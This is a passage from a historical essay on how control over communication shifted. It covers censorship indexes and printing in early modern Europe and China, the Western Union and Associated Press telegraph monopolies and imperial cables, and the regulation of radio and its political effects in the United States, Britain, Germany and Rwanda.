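Compliance seemed to weaken with distance. The Paris index reduced the chance by 2.3 points within 250 kilometers of the city and by 1.3 points farther out. But for most indexes, the estimated difference between near and far was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Political borders mattered too. Munich's index of 1582 lowered the chance by 1.2 points inside Bavaria and had no clear effect outside it.

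The later indexes had almost no effect on Protestant authors, but those of Rome and Parma reduced the printing of other condemned writers. By then the Church had permanently lost the Protestant presses, but it was still able to recentralize control over debate among Catholics. This suggests that its losses in the 1520s depended as much on who governed the printers as on how fast they could print.

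Becker and colleagues also studied where creative people settled, using a German biographical dictionary to compare the birthplaces and places of death of 3,670 notable people born before 1650. About four-fifths had moved. Among cities with similar total printing output, those that printed more condemned authors attracted more of these people. The pattern appeared in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, where such books were not unusual. In *The unintended consequences of censorship*, a summary for general readers, Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) concluded that the Church had suppressed dissent but lost creative minds as a result.

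That goes further than the evidence. A lively city could attract both scholars and daring printers, and a dictionary of births and deaths does not record why anyone moved. The association is also small, with 100 more condemned books in a decade corresponding to about 0.1 more notable arrivals.

### How Venice gave in

A border protected printers from foreign censors only while their own government was willing to offend its neighbors. Venice produced about three-quarters of Italy's books in the sixteenth century, and until the 1540s its government mostly ignored papal complaints about them. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, attribute this freedom to Venice's good relations with England and with the league of Protestant princes in Germany. In 1547 Henry VIII died and the Holy Roman Emperor defeated the league. Venice then needed the pope's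 help against the Ottomans, so it set up a tribunal for heresy.

The Venetian government drew up indexes of banned books in 1549 and 1554 but enforced neither, the first because publishers fiercely opposed it. It did enforce the Roman index of 1559. A law of 1569 let inspectors search shops and warehouses, and over the next two years they confiscated thousands of books.

Comino and colleagues compared firms by how many of the books they had printed before 1547 later appeared on an index. After 1559, the more exposed firms' output fell by about 50 percent relative to that of the others. A comparison with German and Swiss publishers suggests that about half of this gap came from a real decline at the exposed firms, and the rest from growth at their less exposed rivals. The exposed firms also lost 3.4 percentage points of market share and survived 38 fewer years on average. These figures may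 somewhat overstate the damage, because the data include only editions with a surviving copy, and readers had good reason to destroy forbidden books.

About 5.5 new firms entered the industry each year before 1559 and seven a year afterward, so it did not become more concentrated in any simple sense. In Germany, competition had made printers harder to control, but in Venice one government could inspect all of them, so a newcomer's best opportunity was to sell what the censors allowed. The biggest losses were in literature in Italian and its dialects. The index of 1559 included Boccaccio and Machiavelli, and the rules that Rome added in 1564 banned obscene books without defining obscenity, so publishers could not easily tell which new novels or plays would be safe.

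The Venetian history also casts some doubt on the wider study. Becker and colleagues date Venice's index to 1549 and find an effect within a decade, even though Venice never enforced that list. Their sample covers cities up to 500 kilometers away, and an author such as Luther could appear on several lists issued within a few years. Their estimates may therefore reflect a general campaign against the listed authors more than the effect of any single index.

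### England's Stationers' Company

The English crown let printers police their own trade. In 1557 Queen Mary and her husband, Philip of Spain, gave a monopoly on printing to the Company of Stationers, a London guild with 97 members. UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* describes the monopoly as a remedy for "seditious and heretical books". Only a few places with special royal permission, such as Oxford and Cambridge universities, were exempt. An illegal press took business from the guild's members, so they had their own reasons to hunt it down. In Coşgel and colleagues' model, the crown gave up some of the gains from printing in return for lower enforcement costs.

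Parliament renewed the arrangement after the civil wars with the Licensing Act of 1662, which allowed presses only in London, York and the universities. According to Gale, a publisher of historical archives, the archbishop of Canterbury licensed books on divinity for southern England and helped choose new master printers. Every work had to carry a license, and the company monitored printing through its register of books. But Gale reports that the government did not enforce the act strictly. The act lapsed in 1679, and Parliament revived it in 1685.

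The act expired for good in May 1695, as much for commercial reasons as for the sake of liberty. Booksellers had gained ground on printers within the company, which weakened its power. The philosopher John Locke lobbied against renewal. He argued that everyone should have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer for it afterward, but Free Speech History's *1695* emphasizes his more practical complaints that the monopoly made books expensive and poor in quality, and that the act let officials search any house on suspicion.

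Printers soon opened shops in Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury. England had no provincial newspapers before 1695 and more than twenty by the early 1720s. The number of newspapers printed each year rose from under a million in 1690 to 14 million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*. Economic growth must account for some of that increase, but printing began to spread outside London so soon after 1695, without any new machine, that the law had clearly been holding it back.

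Some people opposed the change. *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?* (Barber, 2013) found that many lobbied enthusiastically for the prosecution of books and authors, which was still possible after publication. The Stationers wanted their protection back, and their lobbying led to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710. But Primary Sources on Copyright identifies the 1662 act as the last to link censorship formally to the company's profits. Afterward, a government that disliked a pamphlet had to pursue its author or printer without help from a guild that shared its interest in finding them.

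### China

China's history suggests that cheap printing does not undermine authority by itself, since nothing like the Reformation followed its spread there. Chinese printers carved each page in reverse on a wooden block, so a publisher needed no expensive type and could print a few copies, store the blocks and print more when those sold. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, but it offered less of an advantage for a script with thousands of characters than for an alphabet. By the last century of the Ming dynasty, which fell in 1644, commercial publishers were selling novels, almanacs, medical manuals and study guides in large numbers.

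One common explanation is political unity, since a printer who offended the emperor could not move to a neighboring state. Another is that China had no single church whose monopoly a reformer could break. A third is the civil service examinations, which tested candidates on an official set of Confucian texts that the state had printed since the tenth century. Many of the keenest readers therefore wanted to join the government and bought the books it approved. Force also played a part. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor's officials suppressed nearly 3,000 works. Becker and colleagues cite research by Xue, which found that the persecution of intellectuals in that century had lasting effects on literacy.

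Control was never complete, and Ming publishers sold commentaries that departed from the official reading of the classics. Unity cannot be the whole explanation either, because printing flourished under the Song dynasty, which bordered rival states. The examinations are a more likely explanation, because they outlasted several dynasties and gave ambitious scholars a reason to master the official doctrine, however cheap books with other views became.

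## The telegraph: private monopoly, state ownership and imperial control

Unlike the printers who defied Rome, telegraph companies could not pack up and move to another city, because their business depended on poles and wire fixed to the ground. The electric telegraph sent coded pulses of current along a wire, and an operator at the other end wrote them out as words. Samuel Morse opened the first American line, between Washington and Baltimore, in 1844. Messages could now travel faster than a horse, train or ship, but they had to pass through the telegraph company's offices, where staff could read, delay or refuse them. Anyone who could reach the line could tap or cut it.

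### Why the largest network tended to win

A telegraph company spent most of its money building its line, and each message after that cost little more than the operator's time. A newcomer therefore had to pay for a whole second line and then compete with a rival that could afford to cut prices sharply.

The network effect also worked against newcomers. A company with *n* offices can connect *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten offices make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The pairs varied in value, since a link between New York and Chicago carried far more business than one between two villages. But a merchant with customers in many towns had good reason to prefer the company that reached most of those towns.

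Early wires could also carry only one message at a time. Reporters held the line by paying operators to send whole books of the Bible until news arrived, according to Times Higher Education's *The telegraphed dailies* (1995). The telegraph companies responded by limiting each customer to 15 minutes when others were waiting. Blevins, in *News Over the Wires*, a summary of Menahem Blondheim's history of the same name, explains that the one-message limit favored monopoly, because whoever controlled the wire controlled what traveled over it.

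The telegraph also encouraged newspapers to cooperate. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Associated Press Got Its Start 175 Years Ago* describes how, in May 1846, the publisher of the New York *Sun* persuaded four rival papers to share the cost of getting news from the Mexican-American War. Their arrangement grew into the Associated Press (AP), which gathered news once and sent it to all its members.

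### From 75 companies to one

Morse thought the government should own the telegraph. Congress gave him $30,000 for the first line but declined to buy his patent, so he and his partners sold the rights route by route. Companies raised money from businessmen in the towns along each route, and rival inventors patented their own machines. By 1851 the United States had 75 telegraph companies, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. Four of them competed between New York City and Buffalo, and rates fell by more than half.

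Service was often poor. A message from Boston to St. Louis might cross the wires of five companies, and if it arrived garbled or not at all, none of them would take responsibility. Mergers solved that problem but also ended price competition. In 1852 a court ruled that one of the rival machines infringed Morse's patent, and the companies using it merged with Morse's licensees. Over the next few years, the six largest regional firms formed a pool called the Treaty of Six Nations. One of them, Western Union, absorbed its last two big competitors in 1866 and then held more than 90 percent of the market.

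The industry had gone from open to closed in 22 years, much as Wu's cycle predicts. The average price of a message still fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, although Western Union kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar as profit. The more serious political problem was the company's power to choose whom to serve.

Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* points out that few Americans sent telegrams, but nearly everyone who could read saw AP reports in a newspaper. Contemporaries called the AP and Western Union a "double-headed monopoly". Lasar (2011) describes their alliance, which dated from 1867. The AP promised not to support any competing telegraph company, and its member papers promised to use no other news agency. A new paper could join only with the support of existing members in its region, which let them keep out local competitors. In return, Western Union charged the AP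 much less than any rival agency could expect to pay, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*.

This worked against the journalist Henry George, later famous as an economist. When the AP refused to supply his San Francisco newspaper, he set up his own news service in Philadelphia, and Western Union cut him off. Editors who already belonged to the AP had reason to be careful, much like sixteenth-century printers who depended on the city council's business, because a paper that publicly criticized the AP risked losing its membership.

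### The election of 1876

Critics accused the two companies of using this position to help make Rutherford Hayes president. Hayes, a Republican, lost the popular vote in 1876 by more than 250,000. His Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden, was one electoral vote short of victory, with 20 still in dispute. A commission awarded all 20 to Hayes, and angry Democrats renamed the AP the "Hayessociated Press".

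The evidence of slanted coverage is good. William Henry Smith, who ran the AP's western branch, was an Ohio ally of Hayes, and according to The New Yorker (2017), he controlled most of the copy in many small-town papers. Blondheim found that the AP worked to appear objective while its reporting of the dispute strongly favored the Republicans.

The AP did not always serve the Republican Party, however. Shaw's (1967) study of Wisconsin newspapers observed that wire news was presumably less partisan than other reporting because agencies sold it to papers with different politics. Melville Stone, in *The Associated Press*, credited an AP reporter with badly damaging the Republican candidate in 1884, when Smith was the agency's general manager. Stone later held the same job and had the agency's reputation to protect, but the episode is hard to reconcile with a permanent Republican bias.

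Critics also alleged that Western Union showed Tilden's private telegrams to his opponents. According to History News Network, it could have done so, because it kept a copy of every message and anyone with a contact in the company might see the files. Lasar writes that the company secretly passed leading Democrats' telegrams to Smith, who used them to advise Hayes's camp. *Network Nation* (2010), by the historian Richard John, also presents evidence of political meddling by Western Union. Reviewing the book in *The Love of Monopoly*, Wu describes John as almost allergic to conspiracy theories, which makes this evidence more persuasive.

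Some popular accounts go further than the evidence allows. History News Network reports that Western Union leaked a telegram to *The New York Times* to keep Hayes from conceding. But according to Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election*, Republicans didn't need a leak. The former general Daniel Sickles had already telegraphed party leaders in four doubtful states, urging vigilance, when the *Times*'s managing editor reached Republican headquarters at about six in the morning with news from ordinary AP dispatches.

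It is also unclear how some of the telegrams later reached the press. A Senate committee under a Republican chairman obtained the telegrams, kept them for two months and returned them to Western Union, which destroyed most of them. In the summer of 1878, copies of some coded Democratic messages reached the *New York Tribune*, a Republican newspaper. According to *American Heritage*, they revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the officials counting the votes. A lecture published by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says only that the *Tribune* got them "somehow or other". The source could have been the company or someone connected with the committee.

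Western Union could therefore spy on one side and probably did. It is much less certain that this changed the result, because state election boards and the commission decided the election, and both parties were trying to influence the boards. The law gave customers little protection afterward. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected sealed letters in the mail from search without a warrant, but its ruling did not extend to telegrams. When the speculator Jay Gould gained control of Western Union in 1881, many people suspected him of reading competitors' messages, though nobody proved it.

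### Britain buys the wires

Britain also began with private telegraph companies. By the 1860s a few large ones dominated the inland lines and jointly ran the service that supplied news to provincial papers. The papers complained about the quality and price of this service, and merchants complained about the cost of telegrams. In 1868 Parliament authorized the Post Office to buy the companies, and in 1869 it gave the Post Office a monopoly. The state took over the lines in early 1870.

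The purchase cost far more than its promoters had estimated, and the service usually lost money. But anyone could now send 20 words anywhere in the country for a shilling, and the law set very low rates for news. Provincial papers had founded their own cooperative agency, the Press Association, to take advantage of the change, and other agencies could use the wires on the same terms. Both countries had a telegraph monopoly in the 1870s, but an American editor needed the consent of local rivals to get the main wire service, while a British editor could buy from competing agencies. Replacing competing telegraph companies with a state monopoly therefore gave Britain more competition in news. But government employees now handled every inland telegram, so the system depended on the Post Office treating customers fairly.

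Many Americans wanted something similar. According to Revolutions in Communication, Congress considered 96 bills and resolutions about the telegraph and news monopoly between 1870 and 1910. Congress had already passed the Telegraph Act of 1866 to encourage new competitors. Wolff argues in *The Telegraph Act of 1866* that Western Union acknowledged the government's right to take an interest in the business by accepting the act's terms, while conceding that the act is easy to dismiss as weak. When the postmaster general recommended a state-run telegraph in 1873, the company published a long reply that called his statements "erroneous, unjust and personal".

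Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost every later proposal for government control of the telegraph, but President Woodrow Wilson put the telegraph and telephone under the Post Office in 1918, during the First World War. The Post Office raised telephone rates, and its new employees went on strike. The companies got their networks back within a year of the takeover.

### Cables and empire

In India, the colonial government owned the telegraph from the start. It had built about 4,000 miles of line by May 1857, when Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army rebelled. As the rebels took Delhi, telegraph operators there sent a warning north to the Punjab. Two days later, British officers in Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before the soldiers could act together.

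British officials exaggerated when they later claimed that the telegraph had saved India during the rebellion of 1857. The rebels understood its importance and destroyed hundreds of miles of line, and the British needed more than a year to regain control. The telegraph also did not help London direct the war, because no line connected India with Europe until 1865. News of the rebellion took about six weeks to reach Britain.

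Undersea cables then made communication between London and the colonies much faster. Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), a history of telecommunications and international politics, shows that British companies and governments owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cable in 1892 and still more than half in 1908. Britain had the investors, the cable-laying ships and the best access to gutta-percha, the Southeast Asian tree gum that insulated the wires. Nationalizing the inland telegraphs also helped, because shareholders in the old companies invested some of their payout in cables abroad. By 1902 a British-controlled route circled the world, so an enemy would have had to cut it in several places to isolate a colony.

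Governments without their own telegraph lines had to trust whoever ran the lines they used. *Seward's Other Folly* recounts that in the 1860s John Bigelow, the American minister in Paris, warned Secretary of State William Seward that the French authorities would probably read the legation's telegrams before he did. According to the CIA's *America's First Encrypted Cable*, in late 1866 Seward encoded a confidential message about French intervention in Mexico because American and foreign operators would handle it.

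French officers had a similar problem in 1898, when a small expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand met a much larger British-led force at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Herbert Kitchener, the British commander, could send telegrams through Egypt. Marchand had no line of his own, so the French government first heard about the confrontation from the British.

Britain used its advantage most fully in the First World War. Early on August 5, 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to rely on wireless, which anyone could intercept, or on cables that belonged to other countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. He sent one copy of the proposal through American diplomatic channels, over a cable that passed through Britain, and British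 codebreakers read it. The proposal's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Cable ownership also affected what people in neutral countries could read. *Revolutions in Communication* notes that Britain barred the news service of William Randolph Hearst, an American publisher who sympathized with Germany, from British-owned lines. Even in peacetime, the AP, Reuters in London, Havas in Paris and Wolff in Berlin had near-monopolies on telegraphic news in their own territories. Nalbach's *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance* finds that their control extended to overseas empires and independent countries in South America. A newspaper far from Europe could buy foreign news quickly and cheaply, but usually from a single supplier.

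### Governors and envoys on a shorter leash

Two British wars that began within two months of each other suggest that the telegraph had only a limited effect on the independence of distant officials. Historians often say that it ended that independence. Their view is plausible, and Bloom and colleagues found that company managers tended to have less autonomy when private lines connected them to headquarters.

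In November 1878 Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary, feared that Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in southern Africa, would attack the Zulu kingdom against the cabinet's wishes. The cable had not yet reached the Cape, and Hicks Beach complained that he could not control Frere without a telegraph, then added, "I don't know that I could with one." Frere went to war with the Zulu kingdom in January 1879.

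Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, had a telegraph connection to London, but when the cabinet told him in September 1878 to wait before sending a mission to Afghanistan, he sent it anyway. Afghan officers turned it back at the border, and the cabinet went to war in November rather than accept the humiliation. The telegraph let ministers send orders in hours, but an official on the spot could still create a situation that was hard to reverse.

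In *Under the Wire* (2003), David Paull Nickles concluded that the telegraph helped centralize diplomatic decisions in foreign ministries, though expense, garbled messages and the fear of spies made them wary of it. One of his cases is the War of 1812. The United States declared war two days after Britain announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions central to the dispute, and a telegraph might have prevented the declaration.

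Slow communication helped in 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from the *Trent*, a British mail steamer. No transatlantic cable was working, so the British and American governments had time to calm down while they waited for letters. Nickles argued that faster communication put ministers under more pressure to make quick, emotional decisions. The telegraph could therefore make a crisis harder for a minister to control, even as it gave him more control over his own diplomats.

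These cases support the claim that the telegraph moved authority toward the capital, but not that it turned governors and ambassadors into mere messengers. They are individual examples rather than a count of decisions before and after a cable arrived, so they cannot show how much autonomy officials lost.

### Faster news in small towns

The telegraph made newspapers more attractive, though some publishers had expected it to put them out of business. A wire could bring news to a city quickly but could not deliver it to thousands of homes (The Economist, 2009). The economist Tianyi Wang studied how this affected American voters between 1840 and 1852, before Western Union became dominant.

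Only daily papers in the larger cities could generally afford telegraphed news. Small-town weeklies copied it from the dailies, which they received free through the mail under a law of 1792. Wang therefore measured each county's "effective distance" from Washington. Before the telegraph this was the actual distance. Afterward it was the distance to the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph connection to the capital. Wang then estimated:

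*Turnout* = *β* × *effective distance* + population characteristics + county effect + state-by-year effect

The county effect accounts for anything permanent about a county, such as its location, and the state-by-year effect for anything that changed across a whole state at a given election, such as its voting laws. The regression therefore tests whether turnout rose more in the counties that came closer to telegraphed news than in others in the same state.

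Each 100-mile reduction in distance raised turnout in presidential elections by about 1.2 percentage points, and a reduction of 260 miles, one standard deviation, raised it by about 3.2 points. Wang found little evidence that either party gained at the other's expense.

Telegraph companies favored prosperous places, where turnout might have risen anyway. But most of the change in a county's effective distance came from lines that reached cities far away. Fayette, Missouri, had no telegraph in this period, yet its weekly paper received Washington news ten days sooner once the wire reached St. Louis, 120 miles away. The result also held for counties more than 50 miles from any line. The evidence for elections to the House of Representatives is weaker, because the effect appears only after Wang excludes places where a party ran a presidential candidate but apparently none for the House.

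Wang also counted words in 102 small-town weeklies. For each 100-mile reduction, the papers mentioned Congress about 5 percent more often, slavery about 10 percent more often, and their own town about 4 percent less often. The number of newspapers did not change. Readers learned more about national politics and participated in it more, but Washington and the big-city dailies had more influence over what they read.

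The telegraph could also help people organize. Camilo García-Jimeno, Angel Iglesias and Pinar Yildirim studied the temperance crusade of 1873–74, a wave of protests against the liquor trade. They found that news of protests in nearby towns, carried by rail and telegraph, encouraged new ones. Western Union was already dominant by then, but its monopoly did not prevent local groups from learning from one another.

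The telegraph most clearly centralized the power to refuse service, read private messages and select national and foreign news. Each of these powers depended on owning the wire or having an exclusive contract with its owner. Publishing and voting did not become centralized in the same way, because local printers and the mail delivered the news to readers. However, Wang's data end in 1852, so they do not show whether voters gained as much once the AP could decide which newspapers received its reports.

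## Radio: from amateur senders to networks and state broadcasters

Radio could send messages without the wires that had given telegraph companies control over them. In 1899 Guglielmo Marconi sent a wireless signal across the English Channel, and about ten years later thousands of American hobbyists were sending one another Morse code on homemade equipment. By the mid-1930s, two companies supplied most of what Americans heard on the radio in the evening, and in much of Europe a government or a public monopoly ran every station.

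### Amateurs, the navy and RCA

Early amateurs could send with a battery, a spark coil and an antenna, and listen with a cheap crystal. But a spark spread its energy across a wide band of frequencies, so one teenager could drown out other signals for every receiver nearby. Navy officers complained that amateurs interrupted their traffic and sometimes sent warships false orders. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, amid confused wireless reports, Congress passed the country's first radio licensing law.

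The Radio Act of 1912 required every sender to get a federal license. It confined amateurs to one kilowatt of power and to wavelengths of 200 meters or less, which engineers thought nearly useless. But any citizen who applied could get a license, so the act did not cap the number of amateurs. In the 1920s they discovered that short waves could cross an ocean with very little power, and governments later used those waves to broadcast abroad.

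When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government ordered amateurs off the air, and the navy took over most commercial stations. Navy leaders wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress refused. Meanwhile, General Electric was preparing to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to Marconi's British company. Navy officers did not want Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, to dominate wireless as well. At their urging, General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919, and RCA bought out Marconi's American subsidiary. Westinghouse and the telephone company AT&T soon pooled their patents with RCA's, which made it hard for others to manufacture modern equipment.

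### Why listeners came to outnumber senders

RCA's founders expected to sell telegrams. But in November 1920 Westinghouse's Pittsburgh station, KDKA, broadcast the presidential election results, and by the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations. Many belonged to newspapers, shops and manufacturers that wanted publicity for their main business. In 1925 more than 200, about two-fifths of the total, belonged to colleges and other nonprofit organizations.

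Broadcasters, unlike printers, can interfere with each other's work. Each station sends a steady wave at its own frequency and varies the strength of that wave to carry sound. If one station uses 1,000 kilohertz and another drifts to 1,001, a receiver picks up both and produces a whistle at the difference, 1 kilohertz. The whistle carries much farther than intelligible speech, so a station can ruin reception in towns where nobody can make out its programs. Interference worsens at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects these signals back to earth hundreds of miles away. The American broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, which gave 96 channels spaced ten kilohertz apart, six of them reserved for Canada.

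Starting to broadcast also cost far more than starting to listen. A listener could build a crystal set from a few dollars' worth of parts. A station needed a transmitter, a studio and engineers, but it could then reach additional listeners at no extra cost.

Advertising then gave larger broadcasters an advantage. Suppose a program costs $2,000 to make. A single station with 20,000 listeners spends ten cents per listener. If 50 such stations share the program over telephone lines, the cost falls to 0.2 cents per listener, plus line rental. RCA and its partners set up the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) on this principle in 1926, and the network that became the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927.

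However, these economies had not yet determined the outcome when Congress acted. Lendman, in *Robert McChesney's The Political Economy of Media*, summarizes McChesney's finding that commercial advertising hardly existed on American radio until 1928 and was very unpopular throughout the decade. As late as 1929, people in the industry commonly said that few private stations, if any, made money from broadcasting. The law that favored the networks therefore came before most of their revenue.

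### The Radio Act of 1927 and the reallocation of 1928

Through the early 1920s Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, assigned frequencies under the act of 1912, which Congress had written for ships and telegraph operators. In 1926 a federal court ruled in a case against the Zenith company that Hoover had no power to do so. The Federal Judicial Center describes the result as chaos, with broadcasters free to ignore the frequency, power and hours on their licenses. Congress responded in February 1927 with the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could issue licenses of up to three years when doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity."

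Many members of Congress wanted the act to prevent monopoly. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, went through the hearings and debates and found this fear at almost every stage. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, the public would be helpless, because the number of stations was limited. The final act banned monopolies in radio, forbade anyone to own both radio and wire systems, and barred foreigners from holding licenses.

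The commission nevertheless made decisions that helped the largest broadcasters. In 1928 it told 164 stations to justify their existence, and on November 11 it moved most of the country's stations to new frequencies or hours. It set aside 40 of the 90 American channels as clear channels, on each of which one powerful station would broadcast alone at night. Hundreds of other stations had to share the rest. By one count, 21 of 24 stations that the commission placed on clear channels carried network programs. The commission drew up a limit on how many of these stations could carry the same program at once. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1928) records that the commission postponed the rule in October to see how much duplication there was.

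College stations often had to share a channel with a commercial station and fight at hearings in Washington over who got which hours. A station that lost its evening hours lost much of its audience, which made its budget harder to defend. The commission also held that stations with a broad range of programs served the public better than stations that spoke for a single group. It called the latter propaganda stations. A station run by a labor federation or church therefore started at a disadvantage against one run by a department store.

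McChesney's *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993) counts more than 200 nonprofit stations in 1927 and about 65 in 1934, when they accounted for only 2 percent of broadcast time. Educators, unions and religious groups campaigned to reverse the decline. In May 1934 the Senate rejected, by 42 votes to 23, an amendment that would have reserved a quarter of all channels for nonprofit stations. The Communications Act then transferred the Federal Radio Commission's powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which kept the existing system.

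McChesney blames the closing of college stations on the networks' lobbying and on a commission that met with commercial broadcasters but left out nonprofits. Both mattered, but some stations would probably have closed anyway, because the Depression cut their funds while good programs were becoming more expensive.

### Britain's single broadcaster

British officials watched the crowding of the American airwaves and decided to avoid it. In 1922 the Post Office, which already ran the inland telegraph, had the main radio manufacturers form a single company, the British Broadcasting Company. Households paid ten shillings a year for a license to own a receiver, and part of the money went to the company, which carried no commercials. In 1927 the government replaced the company with the BBC, a public corporation under a royal charter.

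The BBC had transmitters all over Britain, so keeping signals apart did not require a single owner. The arrangement gave ministers considerable influence without daily control. During the General Strike of 1926, when unions across the country stopped work, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the company. The cabinet left it alone, and the company kept the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald off the air. John Reith, who ran the company, wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". In the United States, a speaker turned away by NBC could at least try CBS or a local station.

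From 1930 the Dutch government divided the airtime on two transmitters among associations of Catholics, Protestants, socialists and others, each with its own members and programs. Listeners there had fewer stations than Americans but could hear several independent organizations on them.

### Coase and the market for frequencies

The best-known objection to government licensing came from the economist Ronald Coase, who had earlier written a book on the BBC's monopoly. *The Federal Communications Commission* (Coase, 1959) argued that scarcity did not justify licensing, because almost every resource is scarce. If one person grew wheat in a field while another parked cars there, they would interfere with each other. Societies prevent this by giving someone an exclusive right to the land. They could do the same with frequencies and let the owners trade them. As Essential Scholars (2023) explain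 the argument, the aim should be to get the most valuable use from the spectrum, and interference should be managed to serve that aim. Some interference may be worth tolerating if it lets another useful station on the air.

The FCC invited Coase to present the idea in 1959. According to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke". Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that Congress did not let the FCC auction wireless licenses until 1993, and that it excluded radio and television licenses.

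Coase thought that the lawmakers of 1927 had reasoned badly, but Hazlett showed that they knew about the alternative of property rights in frequencies. In 1926 an Illinois court had ordered a newer station, Oak Leaves, to stay at least 50 kilohertz away from the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which had used its frequency longer. The ruling began to establish such a right, and Congress deliberately stopped that development. Hazlett concluded that the bargain protected established broadcasters from newcomers and gave politicians influence over broadcasters.

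Moss and Fein reply that the lawmakers had a coherent reason for rejecting a market. It would have dealt with interference, but it might also have left a few buyers in control of political speech. They compare this to a market in votes, which would give votes to those who wanted them most and still be intolerable. They offer good evidence that the fear was sincere, but it is less useful for explaining why a law against concentration led to networks, and they concede that the FCC did not achieve the diversity Congress had wanted.

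Events before the act suggest that Coase's remedy would not have kept radio in many hands either. In 1925 the Commerce Department stopped issuing new broadcasting licenses, so a newcomer had to buy an existing station. The *Chicago Tribune* could afford one, but the Chicago Federation of Labor could not. Once advertising became profitable, networks and their affiliates would probably have outbid most colleges and churches for frequencies.

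At least with the equipment of the 1920s, somebody had to limit the number of transmitters on each channel to prevent interference. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, points to the value of spectrum that people can use without a license, as Wi-Fi does. But Wi-Fi works at low power over short distances, and a broadcaster needed to reach a whole county. Governments could still decide how many people would share the transmitters and how powerful those transmitters would be. American regulators could have licensed more weak local stations in place of the clear channels in their 1928 plan. The clear channels did benefit the public, because many farmers lived too far from any town to hear a local station at night and would have had worse reception without them.

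### Who held the transmitter

Concentrated ownership matters politically only if broadcasts change what people do. Radio signals offer unusually good natural experiments on this.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse radio reception over several elections. After Germany's democratic government introduced political news that favored its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could get radio. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and his government took control of the broadcasts. In the election of March 5, better reception helped the Nazis. Germany had much the same transmitters and receivers as it had a few months earlier, so the reversal is strong evidence that whether radio helped or hurt the Nazis depended on who controlled its content.

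Radio alone did not decide whether the Nazis succeeded. Their national vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, while the Weimar government still controlled radio. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism was historically strong and backfired where it was weak.

In August 1933 Germany's new Nazi regime introduced a simple "people's receiver" for 76 marks, far less than most sets cost. The receiver mainly gave the propaganda ministry more listeners.

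In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide of the Tutsi minority. Members of the extremist movement had set up a popular radio station, RTLM, the year before. It called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners that the new government would not punish killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal. He measured violence by counting the people later prosecuted in each village. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for organized militia crimes and 432,000 for other attacks.

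A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's coverage raised participation by 12 to 13 percent. Militia violence also rose where neighboring villages had good reception, apparently because people who heard the broadcasts recruited others in person. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the direct effect added about 6,000 militia members and the effect on neighbors about 16,000. In all, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the government's less extreme station, had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that villages with good reception were more violent for other reasons.

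One objection is that radio coverage may not measure exposure, because many villagers had no set and researchers lack detailed knowledge of who listened and where. The problem is smaller if people gathered around a neighbor's radio. The estimate of RTLM's total effect across Rwanda is more doubtful than the estimated difference between villages, since it requires calculating what would have happened without RTLM.

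In the United States, at least, a broadcaster could have influence without owning a station. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, bought time on a chain of independent stations after CBS dropped him, and reached about 30 million listeners a week. He had supported Franklin Roosevelt but turned against him, and in 1936 he backed a rival candidate for president. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) found that exposure to these broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's vote, especially among Catholics. According to a summary on ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang* page, the study used terrain to isolate the effect of the signal and found a reduction of about two percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

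Researchers compare such results using a persuasion rate, the share of people persuaded by a message among those in its audience who did not already agree with it. If six of ten listeners would have voted for Roosevelt and two of those six change their minds, the rate is a third. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's rate at about 28 percent, compared with 11 percent for Fox News in an earlier study. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states.

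Coughlin's access to radio was decentralized in one sense, since he didn't need approval from a network or a party. But he depended on station owners. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code against selling time for controversial opinions, and Coughlin soon lost his network of stations.

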